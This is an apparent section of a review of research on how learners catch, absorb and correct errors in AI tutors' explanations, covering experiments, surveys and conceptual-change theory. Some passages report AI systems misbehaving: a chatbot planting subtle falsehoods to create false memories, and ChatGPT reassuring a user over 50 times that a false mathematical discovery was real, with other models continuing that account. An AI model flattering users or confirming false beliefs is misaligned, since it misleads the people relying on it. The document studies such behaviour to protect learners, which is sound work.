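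The kind of error also affects whether learners catch it. In a later experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues found that shorter answers helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy. False approval, in which students are told that a wrong answer is right, is harder to catch. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on feedback in statistics teaching, reports that 2023 research by Li and others found false approval particularly harmful for this reason. Students have less reason to recheck an answer they have been told is right than one they have been told is wrong. False approval was also a weakness of most of the logic tutors that Yasir and colleagues audited.

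How often the chatbot is wrong probably matters too. A learner who gets wrong feedback on every problem has many chances to notice, and may stop relying on it after a few problems. In the statistics experiment, the chatbot that made the errors was otherwise useful. Real errors often come in clusters. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, most of the exam tasks with faulty feedback had between one and five faulty pieces, but two had at least 30 each. A student could therefore get good feedback on nearly everything and then a wrong explanation of one topic, with no reason from the earlier answers to doubt it.

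Every piece of feedback in the group with constant errors contained a mistake, but learners could still have learned something true from the rest of it. A worked solution with one arithmetic slip can still show a learner which method to use. If the errors were mostly in steps, the learners could have picked up the procedure and corrected the arithmetic themselves. A wrong definition or explanation of a concept gives learners less that they can use.

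People often improve on test questions they have seen before. But the group without feedback also saw the same questions twice and gained less, so repetition alone can't explain the advantage of faulty feedback. The repeated questions don't test transfer, meaning whether learners could use what they had learned on unfamiliar problems. Two questions per lesson are also a coarse measure, since getting one more right raises a lesson's score by half of the maximum.

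Faulty help did less damage in mathematics, most likely because the learners could see that something was wrong and could still use part of what they read. Neither experiment proves this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to give learners of the same subject obvious or subtle errors, at high or low rates, and compare each group with learners who got correct help and learners who got none.

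### Right answers with wrong reasons

A learner with a wrong framing can keep giving correct answers for a long time, so an experiment that counts wrong answers may not detect the framing. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, came closer to testing a framing by giving people correct answers with wrong explanations.

Researchers asked 160 people in the United States to sort pictures of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone first read a correct description of each style and sorted six pictures unaided. They then sorted twelve more. One group worked alone, one saw the right label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other two saw the right label with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations described features of the other styles. The researchers made sure these features seemed to fit the picture, so that a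 glance at the building would not expose the mistake. During this stage, people could click a button to reread the correct descriptions.

Finally, everyone sorted six new pictures without help and described each style in their own words. A language model marked the descriptions, and its marks agreed well with those of two human markers.

| Help with the twelve pictures | Correct on those twelve | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
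|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right label, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right label, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The wrong explanations did not clearly damage people's ability to sort buildings on their own. The group that got them scored about nine points below the group with correct explanations, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.085). The group with wrong explanations scored only two points below the group that saw labels alone. People apparently learned to recognise the styles from the labelled pictures, whether or not the explanations were correct.

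People who had read wrong explanations, however, were significantly worse at describing the styles than people who had seen only labels (*p* = 0.046), so they understood the styles less well than people given no explanation. This result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and the difference between wrong and correct explanations was not significant. Each group had just 40 people.

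The paper concludes that the data do not support the hypothesis that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, although its abstract says they did. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats the abstract's claim in its review of earlier work, describing an architecture experiment as showing that wrong AI explanations harmed people's later performance without the AI.

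The same review raises the good objection that most experiments with wrong explanations measure how accurately people perform with an AI's help. In one, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts. Such a drop may only mean that people trusted the AI too much or too little during the task. Asking people to describe the styles in their own words partly avoids this problem, because they no longer have AI advice to follow.

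If the result holds up, it fits the example of the statistics student who gets full marks in early exercises while misreading the 5% level. A muddled account of the styles does little harm when the task is sorting buildings. It could do more harm in a subject where later lessons build on the reasons, but Spitzer and colleagues gave no later lessons.

### Whether the errors last

All of these experiments tested people during the session or soon after it. Some evidence about longer periods comes from research on false memories, in which people recall things that did not happen. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. Some answered a survey or a chatbot with a fixed script, while others talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model. The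 language model group formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and the number had not fallen a week later.

In one exchange, for example, the chatbot suggested that the robbers had come by car, although in the video they arrived on foot. When the participant went along with this, the chatbot confirmed it, repeated it and explained why the detail mattered. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* notes that earlier research had found that confirmation from an interviewer strengthens false memories, and jonny fears the same kind of confirmation from chatbots that teach.

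People can also pick up false details about something they have read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then discussed it with a chatbot that introduced subtle falsehoods. Others talked to an honest chatbot, read an honest or a misleading summary, or did nothing further. The misleading chatbot increased false memories. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the chatbot also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly, but the experiment tested only immediate recall and gave people a single source.

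A false memory of a getaway car is very different from a wrong framing, because it is a single fact that watching the video again would settle. Nobody taught the participants the truth during the week, so the delayed test shows that a false detail can last when nothing contradicts it. The fourth step of the worry requires a wrong idea to survive correct teaching, which the experiment did not test.

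Studies of AI tutoring can include delayed tests. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, used one in a trial of mathematics practice, though they planted no errors. But disruptions at school can keep students from taking tests. Nagashima and colleagues could not report even their short-term test results because unexpected class cancellations caused many pupils to miss the test. An experiment with wrong framings would also raise an ethical problem. Researchers can mislead volunteers about statistics for an hour and then correct them, but to find out whether a framing lasts through a course, they would have to let students keep believing it for weeks.

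## How learners check a chatbot's explanations, and what makes them check better

Most students say they check at least some of what a chatbot tells them. Yet in the statistics experiment that Stevens described, learners who could use a textbook and search engines had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Both findings can be true because a learner can check in good faith but in a way that can't reveal the mistake. They both concern the second step of the worry, whether the learner notices the error.

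### What students say they do

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a survey that included 1,000 university students in Great Britain. Nearly nine in ten of those who used AI had run into problems with it, most often factual errors, but only 43% of students said they usually or always checked its output. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) breaks that figure down into 15% who always check and 28% who usually do. Another 19% rarely or never do.

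Computer science students report far more checking. On each assignment in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used a model said they had verified its output in at least one way. That standard is easier to meet than "usually or always", and programmers can also check code by running it. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) found that 70% of students working alone checked by reasoning through the answer, 55% ran tests, and only 28% looked at documentation or searched the web. A third reported no checking on team assignments, compared with 12% on individual ones.

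Beginners have little knowledge to reason with. Some people also check only when an answer seems wrong, as some of the statistics learners did. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify, 11% said they never do, and the rest said it depends. One said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Another's rule was to check more when they knew too little to judge the answer, which is a better rule for a beginner.

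Some students check a chatbot's answers using the same chatbot. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students described how they spot false output, and 46% of their comments mentioned some form of verification. About 70% of those comments involved outside checks, such as consulting lecture slides or running the code. The other 30% involved going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question or asking how confident it was.

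Students are weak judges of how well they check a chatbot's answers. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), students strongly endorsed verification but reported less improvement in judging whether an answer was accurate. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) compared how much students thought they over-relied on AI with how much they did in a test. The correlation was 0.355, so their self-assessments accounted for about 13% of the variation in their over-reliance on the test.

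### What researchers observe

Students can be good at spotting errors when asked to look for them. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice questions about mechanics and electromagnetism, each with a solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. The students accepted wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected right ones 21.1% of the time. Deutsch and Oca reverse this result in one sentence, where they describe students as less accurate on the wrong solutions. They also call the students' detection unreliable in their conclusion, although the students caught the error in 70 of 76 cases.

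These students had several advantages over the statistics learners. They had taken or were taking the subject, they knew their task was to judge the solutions, and they had only four to judge. Half of the solutions were wrong, a far higher share than a student would normally meet. If a chatbot got 5 answers in 100 wrong and a student judged them as this group did, the student would catch four or five of the errors but also reject about 20 correct answers, so four in five suspicions would be mistaken. A student whose suspicions keep proving wrong may reasonably stop acting on them.

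Students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse at the task (a correlation of −0.36). With so few students, this correlation could easily be misleading. It also doesn't show that using AI weakens judgement, since students who find the subject hard may use AI more.

In everyday coursework, students have to balance checking a chatbot's answers against getting the assignment done. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations with AI tutors from four courses and found that students mainly used the tutors to extract answers. Where the tutor was part of the course, they copied in assignment questions word for word and asked for solutions. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* found that high achievers tended to hand a task to the AI and then verify the result, while low achievers tended to hand it over and then disengage.

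*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) is more reassuring. It examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz, and concluded that the students did not over-rely on it, since they more often went wrong by ignoring a correct suggestion than by following an incorrect one. But this comparison depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong. If it rarely made mistakes, students had few chances to follow one, however much they trusted it.

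Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. Catching an error also had little effect on the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot's designers can change what a learner sees beside an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested several such changes on 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came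 with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, people rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Explanations also reduced curiosity. About 70% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, compared with 28% after an answer with an explanation. Beginners who ask for an introduction mainly want an explanation, and these results are evidence against the idea that a fuller explanation makes its mistakes easier to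 notice.

In *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, Chen reports a similar trade-off from an experiment in which 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students well. When an AI gave written reasons for its advice, people rejected less of its good advice but accepted more of its bad advice.

Sources helped people resist wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers had also chosen sources that were real and relevant, which a chatbot's own links may not be.

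People also did better when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, as three happened to do. One gave "yes" as the answer to the Brazil question but put Brazil's population at 213 million out of about 430 million. People got 30% of the questions right after a contradictory explanation, compared with 17% after a consistent one. They still accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time when its own explanation contradicted it.

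All of these questions were about single facts, and a wrong framing would give a learner fewer clues to the error. An account of statistics built on the misreading of the 5% level could be internally consistent, and sources might not expose the mistake either. A learner who already thinks that 5% is the chance of a false alarm could open a source that calls a result "significant at the 5% level" and take it as confirmation.

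### Trusting less and learning more

Making learners trust a chatbot less protects them only if they direct their doubt at its wrong answers. The AI in Chen's experiment was right 88% of the time, so people with no tutoring experience (non-tutors), who trusted it more, did better overall with its help than experienced tutors, who often overrode good advice. But the non-tutors' trust hurt them when the AI was wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that when the AI gave a wrong label without reasons, non-tutors got 75.5% of the judgements wrong and tutors 66.0%.

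The 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues tested distrust in a course-like setting. When one version of their chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that sounds equally unsure about everything doesn't help learners tell its good answers from its bad ones, and some may stop using it without replacing it. The researchers therefore call for signals of uncertainty that learners find more credible, and for ways to keep learners engaged once they rely on the chatbot less. Another version gave shorter answers. Besides making faulty logic easier to spot, this might have left learners more time to consult other resources, but they didn't consult them any more than before.

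In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested reminders to double-check in a classroom experiment with 199 students from a university databases course. Students first answered a hard question on their own, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor often explained the question badly, and the average score fell by 0.10 out of 1, but students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

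Students whose tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check for accuracy lost 0.05 of a mark on average, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06). At most, the reminders limited the damage from bad advice on one question, although the paper describes them as improving performance. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to wear off as students get used to the reminders. Some students didn't want to be responsible for checking. One asked for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

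Warnings can change learners' behaviour without making them check the explanations. Nagashima and colleagues had 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo practise simultaneous equations with a tutoring program, in which a cartoon fox gave hints. A message told all the pupils to read the hints carefully, and for a randomly chosen minority it added that the fox could make mistakes. Those pupils asked for more hints than the others (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they made about as many errors and took about as long.

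Oddly, pupils who were warned that Maddox might be wrong responded by asking it for more hints. The researchers suggest that these pupils wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or became less sure of themselves and wanted more support. Programmers had written all the hints in advance and none was wrong, so the experiment could not test whether warned pupils would catch an error.

Training may do more than a warning. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some took a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and revising questions. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of the suggestions left out information it needed,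 so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

When pupils used one of these poor suggestions, those who had taken the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and wrote somewhat better final answers. Which classes took the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The pupils also had the chatbot available while writing their answers, so the scores show how well they used it, not what they learned. The workshop mainly taught pupils to notice when an answer failed to do what they had asked, but an answer can do what they asked and still frame the topic wrongly. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

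Clerc and colleagues also gave the pupils questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their awareness of their own thinking. The scores did not robustly predict how the pupils behaved or performed, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys of checking.

Learners can also gain understanding without any change in trust. In another of Chen's experiments, 92 adults practised calculus for an hour. One group had to explain their reasoning in their own words and got feedback from a language model. On later questions about whether a problem contained enough information to solve, this group scored about 12 percentage points higher than a group that only practised, despite having completed 17 problems to the other group's 59. Explaining an idea can expose a flaw in it, but here the model rated the explanations, and a model with the same wrong framing as the learner would have rated a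 flawed explanation as good.

### A chatbot that kept confirming its own story

Checking can fail badly when a person asks only the chatbot that made the mistake. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in *The New York Times* on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter with no history of mental illness who asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over three weeks of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with powerful uses, including breaking encryption. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. Eventually he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT with this, it conceded, and he gave up the belief.

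Brooks's experience shows that asking a chatbot for a check in the same conversation can fail, even dozens of times, and that a second model can succeed. It doesn't show how common either outcome is, because newspapers tend to report the extreme cases, and people who never consult a second source may never find out that they were wrong. Brooks was also pursuing a supposed discovery rather than reading an introduction to an established field, and he gave up his belief once it was corrected.

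The reporters tested Gemini and Anthropic's Claude by having them take over Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT at several points. Both affirmed the story much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had corrected Brooks when he consulted it in a new conversation. A learner who pastes a long conversation into a second chatbot to check it may therefore get a continuation of the first chatbot's account.

### Checks that need no expertise

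A beginner cannot judge a chatbot's explanation as an expert would, and philosophers discuss the same problem for beginners judging human experts. But some checks require only comparing lists or asking a different question.

University courses often publish a **syllabus** that lists their topics in the order they teach them. A learner can compare it with the chatbot's introduction to see whether the introduction omits a central topic or leaves the foundations until last, which was one of Gould's complaints. This comparison could expose part of a wrong framing, but it would miss most wrong facts. None of the experiments described above tested it.

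**A textbook's contents page** works the same way in more detail. A learner who believes that 5% is the chance of a false alarm might notice a chapter on statistical power and ask what power has to do with false alarms. The contents page can be useful even when the book is unreliable. Most of the textbooks that Cassidy and colleagues examined defined significance wrongly, but such a book may still list the right topics. The list doesn't explain how its topics relate, though, so a learner could check off every heading and keep the wrong framing. The Stevens experiment comes closest to testing this. Having a textbook within reach wasn't enough there, but nobody asked the learners to compare its contents with the chatbot's account.

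**Asking a second model** can catch a wrong fact if the two models make different mistakes. It can also catch a wrong framing that arose in one conversation, as it did for Brooks. It is much less likely to catch a popular misconception that both models learned from similar training text. The learner should start a new conversation and ask the question neutrally, without pasting in the first answer. Apart from the Brooks case and the reporters' test, the evidence on this check is indirect. Asking the same model again is a poorer check. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 questions from a standard test of basic mechanics, 100 times each. On two questions it gave the same wrong answer every time, so a student who relied on repetition would have become more confident in it.

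**Asking where the account breaks down** is in principle the best of the four checks for a wrong framing, because such a framing works on familiar cases and fails on others. The evidence so far is discouraging. In a pilot study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer factual questions with ChatGPT, then answer them again using prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. The prompts did lead people to ask for sources more often, and some who read the sources caught mistakes. One participant checked a source and caught an error in a sum about a Go board, which ChatGPT had miscalculated because it assumed the wrong board size.

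The pilot was small, used a 2024 model and tested facts, so it doesn't show whether the question also works on a misleading framing. Language models also often change correct answers when someone challenges them, so a retraction doesn't prove that the first account was wrong. A more specific question gives the learner something to check. Someone who misreads the 5% significance level could ask what happens when a laboratory tests only drugs that don't work. Every significant result is then a false alarm. The learner can see this without expert help, but they or the chatbot have to think of the example first.

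## Learning theory on which wrong ideas are hard to correct

Suppose the learner never thinks of the laboratory that tests only useless drugs, and still believes that 5% is the chance of a false alarm when they take a good statistics course a year later. The fourth step of the worry is that the course will not correct this belief. Researchers have studied this problem since the late 1970s, when they found that many students keep wrong ideas about science through years of lessons. They call the revision of such ideas *conceptual change*. Their theories disagree about what a wrong idea consists of, and therefore about which ones survive teaching.

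### Filling a gap and changing an idea

In *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, the psychologist Michelene Chi writes that a student may start a lesson knowing nothing about the topic, knowing part of it, or holding an idea that conflicts with what is being taught. A student who knows that the heart's upper chambers are the atria, but not that the lower ones are the ventricles, has a gap that one sentence can fill. Thinking that the heart, rather than the lungs, puts oxygen into the blood is a misconception, and only this last case calls for conceptual change. Chi allows that the conflicting idea may come from school or everyday experience, so the theory could also apply to an idea from a chatbot.

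*Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It* (Chi, 2013) divides conflicting ideas by how they are wrong. An *inaccurate* idea gives the wrong value for a property that the thing really has. The idea that a whale is the size of a salmon is inaccurate, because whales do have a size. An *incommensurate* idea puts the thing in the wrong category, which leads to other wrong expectations. A child who thinks a whale is a fish will expect it to breathe through gills, and learning its true size won't change that. The theory predicts that ordinary correction works on inaccurate ideas but not on incommensurate ones.

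### False beliefs

The simplest kind of inaccurate idea is a *false belief*, a single wrong statement such as "all blood vessels have valves". A teacher can correct it by *refutation*, which means stating the wrong idea and explaining why it is wrong. Here, the teacher would say that veins have valves but arteries don't.

Chi reports that 12 eighth-graders, aged about 13, held 31 stable false beliefs about blood circulation and revised 71% of them after reading sentences that directly refuted them. The data come from de Leeuw's *Students' Beliefs About the Circulatory System* (1993), which gives different counts. Pupils first defined 23 terms, drew the circulatory system and answered questions. They voiced nearly 16 false beliefs each, but most came up only once. De Leeuw kept the 31 that pupils mentioned early and then repeated. The pupils then read a textbook passage, explaining every sentence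 aloud, and took the test again. A belief counted as revised only if the pupil both rejected it and stated the correct idea.

| What the passage did | False beliefs | Revised | Partly revised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the belief directly | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Contradicted it indirectly | 17 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Did not contradict it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

By this count, pupils fully revised 19 of the 31 beliefs (61%), or 19 of the 26 that the passage contradicted (73%). The passage directly refuted only nine. Chi takes the 71% from a later analysis, which may have used other criteria. On either count, pupils gave up most of the false beliefs that the passage contradicted. They kept all five that it did not contradict, which is a reason to doubt that further study corrects a mistake unless some of it bears on that mistake. Stating the truth ("the lungs oxygenate blood") worked about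 as well as denying the error, although the numbers are too small to show whether one works better.

De Leeuw also tested whether a mistake becomes harder to remove as more ideas come to depend on it, an assumption behind much of the worry about framings. For 16 of the false beliefs, de Leeuw could map which of the pupil's other ideas followed from them. Pupils fully revised 13 of the 16, even though each of those had led to nearly seven further ideas on average. Only one belief survived intact, and it had led to a single further idea. The study had only 12 pupils, so this is far from conclusive, and explaining each sentence aloud probably made them more attentive than ordinary readers. Still, the result does not support the idea that a mistake becomes permanent once a learner has built on it.

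### Flawed mental models

A *flawed mental model* is a set of wrong beliefs that fit together and give consistent wrong predictions. Chi's main example is the circulation of the blood. Blood actually travels in two loops, first from the heart to the lungs, where it picks up oxygen, and back, then from the heart around the rest of the body and back. About half the students in the studies by Chi and others thought there was only one loop, in which the heart adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it around the body, and the blood returns to the heart for more oxygen.

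Suppose a student with the single-loop model reads that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, while the left side pumps it to other parts of the body. An expert would see two loops in that sentence. The student already believes that blood carries oxygen from the heart to wherever it goes, so they take the sentence to mean that blood delivers oxygen to the lungs too. They notice no conflict and add the lungs to the wrong model as another destination.

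The sentence was true, and the student understood every word of it. A sentence saying that blood reaches the lungs short of oxygen and leaves with more would have been much harder to fit into the single-loop model, because it contradicts an assumption the model depends on. The statistics student makes the same kind of mistake after hearing a lecture on power and concluding that power is only about missed discoveries.

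Knowing many facts doesn't protect a student from this. Chi reports that the 22 students with a single-loop model held between 5 and 35 correct beliefs about the circulation, and four of them held at least 25. Such a student could get a high mark on an exam that tested separate facts. The error may matter later, since Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi report that medical students with misconceptions about the cardiovascular system were more likely to make inaccurate diagnoses.

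One way to correct a flawed model is to refute its false beliefs one by one until the student rebuilds the whole model. Five of eight students with the single-loop model reached the correct one after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves. Chi also cites a study of children's ideas about the shape of the earth, in which 12 of 20 had the correct model by the fifth grade. Chi concludes from these two groups that teaching or ordinary development corrects such models in over 60% of people, but 28 people is a small sample for that conclusion. One student more or less in the first group would change its success rate by more than 12 percentage points.

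A refutation can also address the wrong belief. Some young children who hear that the earth is round decide that it is round and flat, like a pancake. They accept the correction but keep their assumption that the ground is flat.

A teacher can instead confront a student's whole model at once. In *Effectiveness of Holistic Mental Model Confrontation in Driving Conceptual Change*, a thesis that Chi directed, Gadgil (2009) tested this with 64 university students who all began with the single-loop model. One group compared a diagram of their own model with the correct diagram, and another explained only the correct diagram. Both then read a textbook passage about the heart. A third group read the passage twice and saw no diagrams. Afterwards, 86% of the students who had compared diagrams drew the correct double loop, as did 68% of those who had explained the correct diagram and 65% of those who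 had only read.

The differences between these percentages were not significant. A later journal article with the same title, by Gadgil, Nokes-Malach and Chi, reports that students who compared diagrams were more likely to reach a correct model than students who explained the correct diagram. The group that only read is at least as informative for the argument about chatbots. About two thirds of these students corrected a coherent wrong model after reading only a good textbook passage, and nobody in the experiment drew the plain single loop at the end. This is some of the best evidence for the reply that learners outgrow a bad start. But the students drew their diagrams in the same session, so the thesis doesn't show whether the correction lasted.

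### Category mistakes

A *category mistake* treats something as the wrong kind of thing. Many students think of heat as a substance that a hot object contains and can leak. People imply the same when they ask someone to close the door because it is letting the heat out. On Chi's account, heat is a process in which fast-moving molecules collide with slower ones and speed them up. Students similarly treat force as a fuel when they say that a moving object slows down because it has used up its force.

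Chi argues that refutation fails here because it corrects the wrong part of the idea. Suppose a student believes that coldness flows out of ice into water. A teacher can reply that ice contains no cold substance, but the student could still wonder what other substance it contains. The student's mistake is to think of coldness as something an object could contain, so the teacher has to change the category in which the student places it.

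A 1988 study by Law and Ogborne shows how a willing student can stay stuck. Students wrote computer programs that expressed their own ideas about motion. One student assumed that every motion needs something to supply a force, and she expected her program to show that gravity makes an apple fall. But her rule for gravity applied only when no other external force acted, and she had listed weight and air currents as external forces. When the program failed, she took gravity off the list. It failed again because air currents affect anything in the air. She rewrote the rule and ran into further trouble. With each repair she changed what supplied the force but kept her assumption that every motion needs one.

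Some category mistakes are easy to correct. Most children accept that a whale is a mammal once someone tells them, because they already know about mammals. Chi names two conditions for correcting such a mistake: students must realise that they have the wrong category, and they must know the right one. Heat is harder to learn about because students may not know the right category. It belongs with what Chi calls *emergent* processes, in which a pattern arises from many similar interactions and nobody directs it. Geese, for example, fly in a V because each bird seeks the place where flying takes the least effort, whereas planes fly in a V because the lead pilot tells the others where to go. Students who think every pattern has a director have no category for the geese, heat transfer or natural selection. The remedy is to teach what emergent processes have in common before saying that heat transfer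 is one of them. Chi reports early successes with this method.

Thousands of studies document wrong ideas about force, heat and similar topics, and attempts to change them, so there is little doubt that these ideas resist teaching. The category explanation for this resistance is less certain. Much of its support comes from comparing physics with the circulation of the blood, but De Leeuw, whose results fit the theory, pointed out that the circulation also involves less mathematics and depends less on general principles. The theory also becomes circular if researchers conclude that an idea is a category mistake because students won't give it up. In a fair test, researchers would classify a set of ideas before seeing which ones survive teaching.

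Results from studies of refutation also don't divide as neatly as the theory suggests. Gadgil cites a 2003 study in which sixth-graders learned more about energy from a text that refuted two common misconceptions than from a standard text, but also cites other studies in which refutation texts had no advantage.

### Early knowledge as loose pieces

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks Chi and many others are wrong to look for one naive concept that turns into one expert concept (diSessa, 2002, *Why "Conceptual Ecology" Is a Good Idea*). His view, known as *knowledge in pieces*, is that beginners have many small intuitions, each tied to certain situations. Two examples are "more effort gives a bigger result" and "things that are out of balance return to balance". Neither is true or false in general. An expert uses many of the same intuitions, but has reorganised them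 and knows when each applies. Teaching should therefore reuse a beginner's intuitions rather than try to remove them.

diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, supports this with a close study of six high-school students in a three-hour unit on warming and cooling. The researchers wanted to teach Newton's law of cooling, which says that an object's temperature changes at a rate proportional to the difference between it and its surroundings:

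d*T*/d*t* = *k*(*T*ₐ − *T*),

where *T* is the object's temperature, *T*ₐ that of its surroundings, and *k* a constant. If milk at 5°C stands in a room at 25°C, the difference is 20 degrees. By the time the milk reaches 15°C, the difference has halved, so it warms half as fast.

The students had measured how water warms and cools, but no one had taught them why the change is fast at first and slow later. When the teacher asked, one student answered that liquids like to be in equilibrium, so they "freak out" and work harder to get back when they are far from it, and calm down as they get closer. His answer combined the intuition about balance with the one about effort. His classmates laughed and adopted the explanation. They later dropped the talk of liquids having feelings but kept the idea that the temperature difference drives the rate of change.

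By Chi's account, this should not have led to correct science, because the student treated an emergent process as the work of an agent with a goal. diSessa presents the case as proof that such thinking can lead there, while accepting that it is uncommon. But Newton's law of cooling describes how fast temperatures converge, not what the molecules do. A student could learn it perfectly and still think of heat as a substance, so the class may have found the right law without correcting how they categorized heat.

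The two sides also disagree about whether beginners' ideas are coherent. According to diSessa, his team and another got opposite results when they tested whether children think consistently about force, and a later study in five countries, which applied both teams' scoring methods, supported his team's result. DiSessa is a party to the dispute, but his view also fits rather well with de Leeuw's test of Chi's theory, in which pupils voiced most of their false beliefs only once.

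### Old ideas that persist beside new ones

Other researchers think that learners seldom lose an old idea. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, argues that a scientific idea joins the earlier one in memory, and that people give the right answer by suppressing the wrong one. The evidence comes mainly from response times and brain scans. People take longer to answer a science question correctly when a common misconception would lead to a different answer. Scans of people giving such correct answers show brain activity typical of inhibition, the mental function that holds back a response.

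Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* describes one of the experiments, in which Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as fast as they could. All the students had taken more than three college courses in mathematics and science. People are slower to accept, for example, that the earth orbits the sun than that the moon orbits the earth. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace" a person's first intuitions. An earlier paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), points out that if learning really restructured the old ideas, people should no longer be able to access them, yet such ideas reappear in patients with Alzheimer's disease.

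Potvin considers surviving misconceptions the only possible explanation for the delays, but there are others. The pieces diSessa describes would also stay available after learning, and could interfere with a correct answer in the same way. People also see the sun cross the sky every day, so the intuition that it moves may be constantly renewed rather than left over from childhood. Since the slow answers are still correct, the delay matters in practice only if people in a hurry fall back on the old idea, which they sometimes do.

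Potvin draws on the coexistence view to give advice that conflicts with refutation: teach students with little background the correct model first and discuss its rivals afterwards. A teacher who brings up a misconception to discredit it may make it more familiar, and people tend to find familiar ideas more credible. Such students also have no other account, so they may interpret any awkward fact through the misconception. The evidence from the circulation studies is mixed. De Leeuw's pupils did about as well when the text never mentioned their mistake, as Potvin would expect, but the students in Gadgil's experiment who studied a diagram of their own wrong model did at least as well as the rest.

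### What each theory predicts about a chatbot's framing

None of these theories deals with chatbots, but each can be applied to the student who thinks that 5% is the chance that a significant finding is false. In Chi's terms, this looks like a flawed mental model, because it is coherent and leads to consistent but wrong predictions about replication and power. A teacher can contradict its central assumption in one sentence, saying that the 5% is a share of the tests in which there is no real effect. Chi's theory predicts that most students will recover if the course includes that sentence and they notice that it conflicts with their belief. It also predicts that if the course only adds true material about power and replication, students will absorb that material into the wrong model.

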